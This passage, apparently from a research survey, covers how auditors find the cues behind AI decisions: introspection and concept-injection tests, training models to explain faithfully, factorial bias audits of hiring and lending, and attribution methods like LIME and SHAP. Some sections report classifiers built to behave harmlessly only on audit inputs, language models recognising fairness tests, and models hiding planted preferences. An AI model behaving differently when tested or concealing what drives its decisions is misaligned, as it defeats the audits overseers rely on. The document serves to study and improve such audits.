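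It also doesn't show that the models consulted their decision process. Plunkett and colleagues acknowledge that fine-tuning on the choices could have, as a side effect, disposed the models to state the right weights without introspecting. Morris and Plunkett (2025), in *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing*, argue that tests of introspection need to exclude such causal bypassing, in which an intervention produces accurate reports by a route that doesn't pass through the internal state being reported.

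How a report came to be accurate matters to an auditor because it can affect whether the report stays accurate after further training. If that training makes the model indifferent to ceilings, a report that depends on the decision process should change too, but a report learned alongside the old preference might stay the same and become false.

### Injected concepts

One way to reduce the risk of bypassing is to change the model's internal state directly and see whether its report changes. According to *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B*, Morris and Plunkett consider concept injection the test that does most to rule out bypassing. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, introduced the method, which works as follows:

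1. Record the model's internal activity while it processes a prompt about a concept, such as bread, and while it processes neutral prompts. The difference between the two is a list of numbers, v, that represents the concept.
2. Tell the model that a researcher may inject a "thought" into it, and ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
3. At one layer of the network, replace the internal activity h with h + αv, where α sets the strength of the injection.

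Space Daily's *Researchers slipped a single word, 'bread', directly into an AI model's own* (2026) reports that Claude Opus detected an injected concept about one time in five and gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Anthropic, where Lindsey works, stresses that the model could recognise the injection before mentioning the concept, so it wasn't merely noticing an odd word in its own output. Lindsey calls the ability "highly unreliable and context-dependent".

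Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two large open models with 821 concepts. When they injected a concept at the most favourable layer, Qwen3-235B reported an injection in 53.9% of coherent trials and Llama 3.1 405B in 31.7%. Neither gave a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 control trials and Llama 50. The models were much worse at naming the concept, which Qwen did 13.9% of the time and Llama 12.9%, even at the best layers.

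"Apple" made up 74.8% of the wrong concepts Qwen named, and it was also Llama's most common wrong answer. The wrong guesses tended to be common, concrete and pleasant words, and had no evident connection to the injected concept. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something unusual has happened but not what it is, and then make up the content. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's account of how people explain themselves.

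On this view, the correct names are a by-product of the injection, because adding the numbers for "bread" makes a model more likely to say "bread" whether or not it has detected anything. One experiment supports this view, since Qwen named the concept far less often when the researchers stopped the injection before its answer began.

An injection can also make a model say "yes" too readily. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to say that *another* model had received an injection as to say that it had received one itself. Even at one of the better layers, it said it felt as though it had hands in 29% of trials, and in 16.3% it answered "yes" when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" more often than this when asked whether it had received an injection itself, so Lederman and Mahowald think some of its detection is genuine.

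Other results suggest that a model may have information that it doesn't report. *Latent Introspection* (Kulveit, 2026) studied a smaller Qwen model that denied having received an injection. The logit lens, which estimates a model's likely answer at each layer, showed clear signs of detection in the middle of the network that weakened in the final layers. Giving the model accurate information about how AI introspection works raised its sensitivity to injections from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives rose by only 0.6%. Lederman and Mahowald found similar traces in larger models. In trials where those models answered "no", the odds of "yes" in the middle layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection. If these signals reflect real detection, information is being lost between the middle layers and the model's answer.

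The post *Introspection or entropy* tests whether injection merely shifts yes-or-no answers. The *Latent Introspection* reply explains that the injection is switched off before the model answers. The model could still identify the injected concept to some extent, which a general tendency to say "yes" can't explain. With nine concepts to choose from, the information recovered about the right one rose from 0.61 to 1.05 bits when the model was given an explanation of introspection. Perfect identification of nine equally common concepts would recover 3.17 bits, so the signal is real but weak.

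The whole effect is also hard to reproduce consistently. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* found no effect in the same model in which Lederman and Mahowald found detection, but it used a stricter criterion, requiring the model to both detect the injection and name the concept. Shiller (2026), in *LLM Introspection*, repeated existing experiments on a wide range of models in December 2026 and calls the results "fairly messy". He finds that explanations without introspection can account for much of the effect, which he thinks weakens the case for introspection. Open models may not be the best place to look, however, because the most plausible candidates belong to the leading companies. Outsiders can't run these experiments on those models, so Shiller argues that researchers with access now have to show that their models are different.

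### Noticing a concept and naming a cause

Even a future model that always named the injected concept in these tests might not be able to name the feature behind a verdict. An injection is an abnormal disturbance, and a model might detect it simply because it is abnormal. Snow is normal in a photograph of a wolf, and a classifier that relies on it is working as its training shaped it, so the ability to detect anomalies would not reveal that reliance.

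A model may also be able to name its active concepts without being able to identify which ones affect its answer. Suppose two language models classify animals from descriptions of the wolf and husky photographs. One follows the snow-using rule and the other ignores snow. Both are given a description of an animal with a long muzzle and a collar standing in snow, and both represent all of those features internally. With perfect access to their active concepts, both would list snow, muzzle and collar, even though the first model answers "wolf" only because of the snow and the second answers "husky" because of the collar. To name the decisive feature, a model needs information about what its answer would have been if that feature had been different.

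Concept injection is therefore mainly evidence about whether internal information can reach a report at all. Plunkett and colleagues' experiment addresses cues more directly, because a weight describes how much an attribute changes a choice. But their prompts listed the five attributes, so the models didn't have to work out which features they were using.

### Rewarding explanations for naming what mattered

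Cheah, Siegel and colleagues trained models on exactly this kind of difference. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, describe a method, published in July 2026, that turns the hint test into a source of rewards:

1. As in the hint test, add one factor to a question. The factor counts as influential if the model's decision changes.
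2. In a fresh conversation, show the model the altered question and its new decision, and ask for an explanation.
3. Give a reward of 1 if the explanation mentions an influential factor or leaves out one that had no influence, and 0 otherwise.
4. Adjust the model so that explanations like the rewarded ones become more likely.

In their example, Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model's answer is that Jordan wants to be helpful. When the researchers add one word, so that Jordan *secretly* stays late, the answer changes to Jordan wanting to take credit. Because the answer changed, an explanation earns the reward only if it mentions the secrecy. If the answer had stayed the same, mentioning the secrecy would have earned no reward.

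Half of the added factors were influential, so a model that always or never mentioned the factor would earn the reward only half the time. The final score is the correlation, across all the examples, between whether the factor was influential and whether the model mentioned it. The score is 0 for either of those strategies and 1 for a model that mentions exactly the influential factors.

The researchers trained two small models, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, with two kinds of factor. One was a random word, such as "secretly", and the other was a hint about what the user or someone else believed, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A." Before any training, the models had almost no ability to tell which factors changed their own decisions. When asked directly, their answers correlated with the truth at between −0.01 and 0.11. After training with rewards, the explanations scored as follows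 on new questions from the same sources:

| Factor in training and test | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Random word | 0.536 | 0.404 |
| Hint | 0.664 | 0.607 |

If a model makes both kinds of mistake equally often, a score of 0.664 means it is right about 83% of the time, and a score of 0.404 means about 70%. On question sets not used in training, scores reached 0.691.

Cheah and colleagues also tried ordinary fine-tuning, training models to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether a factor had changed their decision. The models became much better at answering this question, but when explaining a decision, they often wrote that the word had made no difference. This suggests that having access to an influence and disclosing it are separate problems. The paper gives the same pair of scores on hints (0.664 and 0.607) for both training methods, so one pair may be a copying error.

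Before training, the researchers labelled which factors influenced the model's decisions. They never updated those labels, although training could change the decisions. A model's score might then rise partly because its decisions had drifted towards the old labels. The paper is also inconsistent about whether the final scores use the trained model's decisions or the original model's. If they use the original model's, they don't measure whether the trained model explains its own decisions.

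The reward also treats a factor as "decisive" only if adding it changes the verdict. Suppose the researchers added snow to the 50 photographs of wolves and huskies that have none. Forty verdicts would change to "wolf", and the model would be rewarded for mentioning the snow. The other ten animals already have a long muzzle and no collar, so their verdict would stay "wolf". For those, the model would be rewarded only if it left out the snow, even though snow is sufficient for the verdict. A model trained this way learns to report necessary features but omit those that are sufficient but not necessary.

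### Learning what examiners insert

The main worry about this training is that a model may learn to recognise the factors examiners insert without learning to report its own. Cheah and colleagues tested this by training models on one kind of factor, random words or hints, and testing them on the other. Llama showed some transfer from random words to hints, but it scored only 0.178 on hints, compared with 0.664 when trained on them directly. Training on hints didn't help with random words, and Qwen showed no comparable transfer in either direction. The researchers took Llama's result as suggestive evidence that it had partly learned a general rule of disclosing what influences it. They had not expected any transfer, since a random adverb and a teacher's opinion have little in common. But the effect was weak and appeared in only one of the two models and in one direction, so it does little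 to ease the worry.

Even the stronger results within each kind don't show that models have self-knowledge, because a model can do well on hints without it. When the model writes its explanation, it can see both the hint and its own answer, so it could simply mention the hint whenever the two agree. Suppose hints change the answer to 50 of 100 questions, always to the hinted option, and the model already favoured the hinted option on 20 of the other 50. This rule would be right 80 times and would score 0.65, about as high as the trained models. An outsider who saw the same question and answer could apply the rule equally well.

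Random words leave less room for such a rule, but an outsider could still often guess that "secretly" would make someone look less generous. Cheah and colleagues did check for two cruder tricks. The models weren't copying large parts of the question to make sure they included the factor, but their explanations became shorter, especially when they mentioned no influence. The researchers call this a risk-averse strategy and warn that shorter explanations may omit context that a human overseer needs.

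A better test would be to train a second model to judge, from the question and the first model's answer, whether the added factor had changed the answer. If the second model did as well as the first, the training would have taught the first model to interpret its answers rather than to access its own decision process. That skill might still be useful, but researchers would have no special reason to ask the model about itself.

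Another test would use a cue that nobody inserts into the question. Researchers could fine-tune a model until it relied on snow, train it to disclose teachers' opinions and random words, and then ask it to explain its verdicts on wolves. If it began to mention the snow when the snow mattered, and only then, the training would have taught it something about its own cues. Plunkett and colleagues' results give some reason for hope, since training on random preferences improved reports about preferences the models already had. But those reports all concerned weights for listed attributes, and finding an unsuspected shortcut requires a model to mention a feature nobody has listed. The researchers also say they haven't tested whether the benefit extends to other kinds of internal process.

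## Finding the cues by changing the inputs

An investigator who can't rely on a model's account of its decisions can instead send it inputs that differ in known ways and compare the outputs. This requires only black-box access and works whether or not the model can explain its decisions. The hard part is choosing which features to change and making sure nothing else changes with them.

### A designed test

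The full procedure has six steps:

1. List the candidate features, including some that nobody would defend as relevant, such as the order of the items.
2. Build counterfactual inputs, in which the chosen features take new values and everything else stays the same.
3. Vary several features at once. In a full factorial design, every combination of values appears. In a conjoint design, each input usually gets a random combination.
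4. Send each input several times, in separate conversations and in random order.
5. Estimate each feature's main effect, which is the average change in the answer when that feature changes and the others take all their combinations. Then estimate the interactions, which show how far one feature's effect depends on another's value.
6. Give an interval for every estimate, and allow for the number of features tested, because a long list will produce some false alarms.

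Social scientists developed these designs to study people. In *AI Skills Improve Job Prospects* (2026), recruiters chose between pairs of invented candidates, which let the researchers separate attributes that tend to occur together in real candidates. Querying language models costs less than surveying recruiters, and *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (2026) gives this as the reason it could use a full factorial design.

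The third step is the one that investigators are most tempted to skip. On the wolf photograph with snow, a long muzzle and no collar, no single edit changes the verdict, so none of the three features would seem to matter. The full design uses all eight combinations and gives these results:

| Feature or combination | Effect on the share of "wolf" verdicts |
|---|---|
| Snow | +0.75 |
| Long muzzle | +0.25 |
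| No collar | +0.25 |
| Muzzle and collar interacting, without snow | +1 |
| Muzzle and collar interacting, with snow | 0 |

All four pictures with snow are labeled "wolf", but only one of the four without snow is, so the main effect of snow is 0.75. The last two rows show how much more the muzzle matters when there is no collar. Without snow, a long muzzle changes the label only if the collar is missing, so the difference is 1. With snow, it never changes the label, so the difference is 0.

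The main effects alone would suggest that a long muzzle always helps a little. With the interactions, the investigator can recover the rule exactly:

wolf = S + (M × D) − (S × M × D)

The number of combinations doubles with each yes-or-no feature, so ten features need 1,024 inputs and 20 need more than a million. Random combinations are usually enough to estimate main effects, but they give poor estimates of interactions among many features. Examining one overdetermined verdict takes fewer inputs if the investigator changes features in pairs, because 20 features form only 190 pairs. Pairs are enough for the wolf photograph, but if three separate sets of features were each enough for the verdict, the investigator would have to change at least three features together.

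### How many answers, and of what kind

Detecting a small effect takes many answers. If a model accepts about half of all applications, 2,100 independent answers to each of two versions give a 95% interval of roughly ±3 percentage points for the difference between them. Those answers should come from many different applications, because sending one application 2,100 times would only show what the model does with that one.

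Whether a test reveals a cue can also depend on the form of answer it asks for. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) wrote a résumé for each of 14 jobs. They removed three required qualifications, singly and in every combination, and added three preferred ones in the same way. Four open-weight models judged each version 20 times. For a software engineering job, removing all three required qualifications lowered the average score given by one model, MiniMax-M3, from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100. But when asked for a yes-or-no decision, the model shortlisted every version every time.

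A test that recorded only decisions would have found no effect, because this applicant's shortlisting didn't depend on those qualifications. But a drop of 12.5 points could easily change the outcome for someone nearer the threshold. Investigators can therefore use scores to find possible cues, then test those cues on borderline cases to see whether they change decisions.

### Auditing decisions about people

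*White Men Without Degrees Receive the Lowest Ratings from Large Language Models* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a full factorial design on 18 models from 12 groups of developers. The models rated applicants for a loan, a job and a rented flat from 0 to 100. The applicants varied in gender, race, age, citizenship and education, while their finances or work record stayed the same within each setting. Each attribute had two values, which makes 32 profiles, and each model rated every profile ten times in each setting, giving 17,280 ratings.

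The effect of an attribute was its average over the models and over the 16 combinations of the other four attributes:

effect = average of [mean rating with the attribute − mean rating without it]

Researchers call this the average marginal component effect. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) defines it, for studies where people choose between options, as the mean change in the probability that an option is chosen when one value replaces a reference value. The table gives Chupilkin's main results in rating points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

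| Change | Loan | Job | Flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman instead of man | 0.53 (0.26 to 0.81) | 0.37 (0.17 to 0.57) | 0.72 (0.43 to 1.02) |
| Black instead of White | 0.94 (0.31 to 1.58) | 1.14 (0.67 to 1.61) | 1.62 (1.20 to 2.04) |
| Degree instead of no degree | 1.54 (0.66 to 2.42) | 2.13 (1.41 to 2.85) | 1.22 (0.14 to 2.29) |

Almost all of the disadvantage for White men without degrees comes from three separate preferences. Interactions between the attributes contribute very little, although the paper's title might suggest that models react to one particular combination. In the job setting, the group averaged 92.71, and adding up the three separate effects predicts 92.86. The predictions for the loan and the flat are also within about 0.1 points of the observed averages.

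These effects are small, and a difference of one or two points may not change any decision. The results cover many models, but they are based on only one loan application, one job candidate and one tenant. The prompts also stated race and gender outright, which real applications rarely do.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, instead used names to signal race and gender. They gave five models 12 job applications, 12 credit applications and 12 descriptions of emergency patients, using 40 pairs of names. The models rated cases one at a time, made yes-or-no decisions, or ranked four cases together. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

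The two audits' estimates are close, although their findings seem to contradict each other. In hiring, Vohra and Ravikiran found that Black names raised ratings by 0.047 on a scale from 1 to 5, or 1.2% of its range. Chupilkin's effect of 1.14 points is 1.1% of the range from 0 to 100. This comparison is loose, because models may use the two scales differently. Still, the studies differ more in the strength of their evidence than in the size of the effect. The interval around the 0.047 estimate runs from 0.002 to 0.092, and among 36 comparisons with no real effect, about two would look significant by chance.

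Vohra and Ravikiran also checked what their ranking test could detect by planting disparities of known size in the medical rankings. The analysis recovered a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it couldn't distinguish gaps of 0.10 or 0.05 from zero. A check like this makes a null result much more informative, because readers can see which effects the audit would have missed.

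The order of the candidates mattered at least as much as their names seemed to. Being listed first raised a candidate's ranking by 0.11 places, about twice the largest demographic effect, though the difference between the two effects was not statistically clear. Roy and colleagues found instead that their four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second, and that two of the models picked it less than half the time when it came first. An auditor therefore can't correct for order by a fixed amount and has to present the candidates in every order or in random order.

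### Tying two features together and then separating them

Those audits measured how features affect a model's existing judgements. A related design tests which of two features a model picks up from examples when both fit equally well, as shape and location did in the pictures of stars and moons. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, used it to find out whether language models predict people's choices from their values or from surface features such as style:

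1. Show the model up to 40 choices by one user. The chosen option always combines the same value with the same surface feature. For example, the user always prefers an assistant that avoids harm and writes formally to one that promotes justice and writes informally.
2. Swap the surface features. One option now avoids harm but writes informally, and the other promotes justice but writes formally.
3. Ask which of the two this user would choose, and record how often the model's prediction follows the value.

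A model that guessed would follow the value half the time. The nine models followed it at an average rate of 0.30, and every model was below 0.5. Showing more examples made almost no difference. Asking the models to reason step by step lowered the rate to 0.25, and telling them explicitly to generalise from the value raised it only to 0.33.

The examples supported both predictions equally, so the models weren't clearly wrong, and Ashkinaze and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction based on the value isn't always the reasonable one. The result with explicit instructions is harder to excuse, since those instructions removed the ambiguity. When the researchers named the values, the models matched options to them well, which suggests that the models struggled to infer the value from the examples. All nine models date from 2024 or the first half of 2025, so newer models may behave differently.

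### Scores estimated from queries

Designed tests work best with a short list of features. LIME and related methods instead treat every word, patch of an image or column of a table as a candidate, and estimate an attribution score for each. LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, explains a single verdict in four steps:

1. Divide the input into parts, such as words or patches of similar colour.
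2. Make many copies in which random parts are hidden, and query the classifier on each.
3. Fit a weighted sum of the parts to the classifier's answers, giving more weight to copies that resemble the original.
4. Report the parts with the largest coefficients.

In the third step, the user has to decide how large a neighbourhood to explain, since the classifier doesn't determine it, and this choice can change the scores. On the wolf photograph, if hiding a feature counts as removing it and all eight possible copies have equal weight, the coefficients are 0.75 for snow and 0.25 each for the muzzle and the missing collar. If each hidden feature instead cuts a copy's weight to a ninth, snow's coefficient falls to 0.19 and the others to 0.09. As the weights concentrate on the original and its nearest copies, all three approach zero, because no single change affects the verdict.

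Computing exact Shapley values requires every subset of the features. Štrumbelj and Kononenko avoid this by sampling. To estimate snow's share, they would put the features in a random order, pick another possible input at random, and build two hybrids of that input and the wolf photograph. In both hybrids, the values of the features before snow in the order come from the photograph, and the values of those after it come from the other input. Snow itself comes from the photograph in the first hybrid and from the other input in the second. The difference between the classifier's two answers is one sample, and the average of many samples approaches snow's share.

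Suppose the order is snow, muzzle, collar, and the other input is an animal with a long muzzle, a collar and no snow. The hybrids are that animal with snow, which the classifier labels "wolf", and without snow, which it labels "husky", so the sample is 1. If collar comes before snow in the order, both hybrids have a long muzzle and no collar. The classifier labels both "wolf", so the sample is 0. With the other inputs drawn evenly from all eight combinations, the average approaches 0.21.

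Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculate that in the worst case they need about 65,000 samples per feature to be 99% sure of an error below 0.01, however many features there are. In their experiments, about a thousand samples already gave a fairly small error. Each sample takes two queries, so nine features in the worst case would need about 1.2 million queries. That is practical for a small classifier on a laptop but takes a lot of computation for a large language model.

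Datta and colleagues let the user choose what to explain. Their quantitative input influence starts from a quantity of interest Q, such as one person's verdict, the share of women hired, or the difference between the shares of women and men hired. The influence of feature *i* is

influence(*i*) = Q(real inputs) − Q(inputs with feature *i* replaced at random)

Across the 100 photographs, replacing the value for snow with one from a random photograph changes 22% of verdicts. Replacing the collar value changes 13%, and replacing the muzzle value changes 10%. On the overdetermined wolf photograph, replacing any one of the three never changes the verdict. But Datta and colleagues also measure the joint influence of a set of features. Replacing both the snow and muzzle values with those from one random photograph changes the wolf's verdict 25% of the time, because 25 of the 100 photographs have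 neither.

These methods are still widely used, especially on tables of data. SHAP, a popular family of methods for estimating Shapley values, has been used in work on clinical trials, intensive care alerts and cancer diagnosis. For language models, researchers often use such methods as a standard of comparison. Teofili and colleagues, for example, used them to judge attribution scores that the models themselves produced.

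### What the scores do not guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, if a method is complete and linear, a large positive score does not guarantee that raising the feature will raise the output, nor does a score of zero guarantee that the feature makes no difference. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, as the efficiency axiom requires. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score that its own function would get alone. SHAP has both properties, as does Integrated Gradients, which adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a path from the baseline to the input.

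Because of these properties, an attribution score may not show how changing an input would affect the output. Suppose a bank's model approves loans on credit score alone. An applicant with a credit score of 680 has a 70% chance of approval, and the baseline applicant, with 500, has a 20% chance. Completeness requires the attribution to be 0.5, the difference between the two chances. If the chance of approval levelled off at 600, ten more points would make no difference to the applicant. If it is still rising at 680, they would help her, and if it peaked at 650 and is now falling, they would hurt her. The attribution is 0.5 in all three cases.

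Bilodeau and colleagues' general result limits how reliably complete and linear scores can show whether a model is sensitive to a feature near some input. Someone who ignores the scores and says "sensitive" with probability *p* is right with probability *p* about sensitive models and 1 − *p* about insensitive ones, so the two probabilities always add up to 1. No rule that uses only complete and linear scores can guarantee a higher total across all the models in question.

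The proof assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the input and that the baseline includes values outside the range the user is asking about. Bilodeau and colleagues say a similar proof would work for features with more than a few separate values. The original proof also assumes that the possible models include enough piecewise linear functions, which is true of ordinary neural networks of reasonable size.

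The result doesn't apply to every case. If the user knows that the model is linear, the scores are reliable. For an infinitesimal change, the model's gradient, which measures its sensitivity at that input, gives the answer directly. The proof doesn't cover the wolf classifier because its features have only two values each. LIME is also a different kind of method. It approximates the model near one input and may be wrong further away.

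Bilodeau and colleagues argue that these methods, including SHAP, can also fail on average, and they support this with experiments on eight standard datasets. This is their response to the possible objection that a guarantee across all possible models is too much to ask, because training doesn't produce arbitrary functions. They recommend defining the question first and then running the model repeatedly to answer it. To find out whether ten more points would help the applicant, the bank can add ten points and run the model again.

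### When an edit changes too much

Even a direct query can mislead if the edited input is unnatural. Factorial designs produce combinations of features that rarely occur together, and LIME covers parts of a photograph with blank patches. A classifier may treat such inputs differently from real ones, so the results may not show which features it relies on in real inputs.

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that someone can exploit this weakness deliberately. They trained a detector to distinguish real records from the altered copies that LIME and SHAP generate. They then built a classifier that applied a discriminatory rule to real records and a harmless rule to altered ones. LIME and SHAP mostly queried the harmless rule, so their explanations could hide the discriminatory feature even though it determined the results for real people. A wolf classifier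 built this way would rely on snow in ordinary photographs and on the muzzle in photographs with blank patches. The trick is much harder when edited inputs look like real ones, because the detector has fewer differences to detect.

Language models can recognise tests without a built-in detector. Vohra and Ravikiran showed models requests they had received earlier and asked what the requests had been for. When the four applications in a request were identical except for names suggesting different races, the models described 89% of the requests as tests of fairness or bias. When the applications also differed in quality, the figure was only 2%. A multiple-choice version of the question was much less reliable, leading models to call 74% of a set of control requests fairness tests even though race didn't vary in them.

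The models also gave equal ranks to all of the identical applications. They did the same with applications that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and described those requests as fairness tests just as often. Closely matching applications and a recognisable test always occurred together, so the experiment can't show whether the ties came from the matching content or from the models recognising a test.

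An edit may change more than the intended feature. Replacing snow with grass makes the bottom of a photograph darker, and the original husky classifier responded to any light patch there. An investigator could check whether brightness matters by replacing the snow with white sand. If the classifier still predicts "wolf", brightness is a better explanation than snow.

Edits to text have the same problem. A name that signals race may also suggest social class. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) varied markers of ethnicity on résumés, such as hobbies and volunteering, which might also suggest job-relevant skills. The researchers therefore ran a control in which the résumés differed only in the languages listed, and used only jobs with no stated language requirement. Résumés from the four language groups still got different results from every model tested. Hobbies are therefore unlikely to explain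 the whole effect, though an employer might value a particular language even when the advertisement doesn't mention it.

Careless sampling can make features correlate again even when each edit changes only the intended feature. Vohra and Ravikiran tested two rewordings of their instructions on a subset of their job applications. Under one rewording, Black names appeared to lower ratings by 0.32 points, but the schedule had assigned Black names to weaker applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the effect under that rewording was −0.01 points. They had designed the audit to prevent this mistake, and they found it only by comparing the quality of the applications assigned to each group of names.

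### Candidates that nobody thought to list

A designed test can't find a cue that is missing from its list. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, let a language model write the list and another program do the testing:

1. Sort the inputs into ten groups of similar ones, and show a language model three from each. It doesn't see the tested model's answers.
2. Ask it to propose concepts that might affect decisions, with instructions for adding each concept to an input and for removing it.
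3. Have another model reject concepts whose edits would change something else as well. This removed 42% of the candidates.
4. Make two versions of each input, one with the concept and one without, and compare the tested model's decisions.
5. Drop any concept that the tested model cites as a reason in more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed.
6. Report the remaining concepts whose effect is statistically significant after correction for the number of concepts.

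The comparison in the fourth step uses only the inputs whose two versions got different decisions. If the concept has no average effect, it should turn rejections into acceptances about as often as the reverse. The effect size is the difference between these two counts divided by the total number of inputs.

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on hiring, loans and university admissions. Their pipeline found gender and ethnicity preferences that earlier researchers had found by hand, and others that those researchers had not looked for. In hiring, QwQ-32B's acceptance rate was 4.0 percentage points higher when résumés showed stronger Spanish, although the job description didn't ask for it. In lending, Gemma 3 27B's approval rate was 4.4 points higher when applications had a formal tone. Claude Sonnet 4's was 3.7 points higher when one added sentence gave the applicant a minority religion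 instead of a majority one, a net difference of about 92 approvals over 2,500 applications. In one pair, the same debt-to-income ratio was described in Claude's reasoning as a serious concern in the rejected version and as acceptable in the approved one, with no mention of religion in either.

To check the method, the researchers planted preferences in a model's instructions and, in half the cases, also told the model to hide them. The pipeline found 34 of the 40 hidden preferences and got the direction right every time. It missed the other six because its check for stated reasons mistook related financial terms for an admission. This is a good result, but it is stronger evidence about the testing than about whether a language model will think of the right candidates, because the researchers chose the 20 planted concepts themselves.

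Automated edits can still produce unlikely inputs and ambiguous results. One loan application ended up with a Hispanic name and a Hindu affiliation, which is possible but unusual. The preference for Spanish could be a preference for a skill or for an ethnic group, and a follow-up test suggested that ethnicity or culture played a part. Results also vary between runs. In five runs on the same model and task, the pipeline found a gender preference every time but a preference for proficient English only four times.

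The statistical test can miss a cue that works in both directions. If a feature helps 50 applicants and harms 50 others, the two counts are equal and the pipeline reports nothing, even though the feature decided 100 outcomes. Roy and colleagues found no significant overall association between an applicant's caste-linked surname and the models' scores, yet the scores for some pairs of otherwise identical résumés differed by more than 20 points, in both directions. They picked out these pairs afterwards, so random variation may explain some of them. Estimating effects separately for each job would help distinguish noise from preferences that cancel out.

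The proposing model is also shown only one application at a time, so nothing leads it to suggest cues that lie outside the application, such as the applicant's place in a list or the wording of the instructions. Arcuschin and colleagues let people add their own cues to test, and these two are the obvious ones to add.

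## Charging for features and for errors

An investigator who edits inputs has to decide which features to change. Another approach leaves that choice to the decision-maker, who starts with every feature hidden and must pay to see any of them. Anyone who pays for information has a reason to skip whatever wouldn't affect the answer, so the purchases may show what the decision-maker relies on. The scheme has four steps:

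1. Hide all the features of an input, but list their names.
2. Let the decision-maker reveal any of them at a price *c* each.
3. Charge a penalty *L* for a wrong verdict.
4. Repeat this with many inputs and several prices, and record the purchases.

The decision-maker should try to keep the average cost per input as low as possible:

cost = c × (number of features bought) + L × (error rate)

Only the ratio of *c* to *L* affects what to buy, since doubling both doubles every total charge. The investigator also has to define "wrong". If the aim is to study the classifier rather than the animals, a verdict should count as wrong when it differs from the one the classifier gives with every feature visible.

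### Choosing a set in advance

Suppose *L* is 100 and the classifier labels a photograph "wolf" if there is snow, or if the muzzle is long and no collar is visible. A buyer knows this rule and how often each combination of features occurs in the 100 photographs, but has to pick one set of features to reveal in all of them. Each error then adds 1 to the average cost per photograph.

| Features bought | Errors in 100 | Cost | at c = 2 | at c = 5 | at c = 10 | at c = 35 |
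|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Snow | 10 | c + 10 | 12 | 15 | 20 | 45 |
| Muzzle and collar | 4 | 2c + 4 | 8 | 14 | 24 | 74 |
| All three | 0 | 3c | 6 | 15 | 30 | 105 |

The set with the lowest total penalty is all three features when the penalty per feature is below 4, the muzzle and collar from 4 to 6, snow alone from 6 to 30, and no features above 30. No other set ever has the lowest total.

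As the penalty per feature rises, snow drops out of the best set at 4 and returns at 6. The muzzle and collar together already reproduce 96 of the 100 verdicts, so adding snow corrects only four errors, which doesn't justify a penalty above 4. At 6, the best set shrinks to one feature, and snow is the best single feature. An investigator who ran the test only at a penalty of 5 would conclude that the classifier ignores snow, although changing the snow reverses 44 of its verdicts.

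A smaller best set therefore need not be part of a larger one. But the number of features in the best set can never rise as the penalty per feature rises. Suppose the best set has k₁ features when the penalty per feature is c₁, and k₂ features when it is a higher value, c₂. At c₁, the first set's total penalty is no greater than the second's, and at c₂ the reverse holds. Adding those two inequalities gives (c₂ − c₁) × (k₂ − k₁) ≤ 0. Consistently choosing more features at higher penalties therefore does not minimise the total penalty.

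The scheme separates this classifier from the one that ignores snow, even though the two disagree on only four photographs. For the classifier that ignores snow, the set with the lowest total charge never includes snow. It is the muzzle and collar below 11, the collar alone from 11 to 33, and empty above 33.

### Buying one feature at a time

A buyer who can look at one feature before deciding whether to pay for another can do better. The obvious rule is to buy a feature if it lowers the expected penalty by more than its price:

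L × (error rate now − expected error rate after seeing the feature) > c

This rule fails on the wolf photographs. Suppose the buyer has paid to learn that there is no snow. Ten of the 50 photographs without snow are "wolf", so always guessing "husky" is wrong 20% of the time. Checking only for a collar still leaves ten errors, because the 30 photographs with a collar are all "husky" but the 20 without one are evenly split between "wolf" and "husky". Checking only the muzzle also leaves ten. Neither feature seems worth buying on its own, but checking both would remove every error.

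The buyer has to count the value of later purchases too. Let b stand for everything seen so far, e(b) for the error rate of the best guess, and V(b) for the lowest expected cost from that point on:

V(b) = the smaller of L × e(b) and the lowest value, over the unseen features i, of c + average V(b and i)

The buyer can solve this by working backwards. If there is no snow and no collar, seeing the muzzle removes a 50% chance of error, so it is worth buying at any price below 50. If the buyer knows only that there is no snow, checking the collar costs c, and 20 of the 50 photographs then need the muzzle as well, which adds 0.4c on average. The total of 1.4c is worth paying to avoid an expected penalty of 20 if c is below about 14.3.

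Below a price of about 14.3, the best plan is to check for snow first, then for a collar if there is no snow, then the muzzle if there is no collar either. The buyer pays for snow in all 100 photographs, the collar in 50 and the muzzle in 20, an average of 1.7 purchases per photograph, and makes no errors. Between about 14.3 and 30, the best plan is to buy only snow, and above 30 it is to buy nothing.

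The procedure can therefore change the answer as much as the price does. At a price of 5, a buyer who chooses a set of features in advance never looks at the snow, while one who buys step by step always looks at it first.

Step-by-step purchases also come close to one meaning of "decisive". In 80 of the 100 photographs, the purchased features are a minimal sufficient set, such as snow alone. In the other 20, they include one feature too many. When a photograph shows a long muzzle, no collar and no snow, the buyer purchases all three features, although the muzzle and the missing collar were enough for "wolf". The buyer had to purchase the snow feature to find out that there was no snow. Purchases therefore show which features might have settled the verdict, given what the buyer knew at the time.

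### When some errors cost more than others

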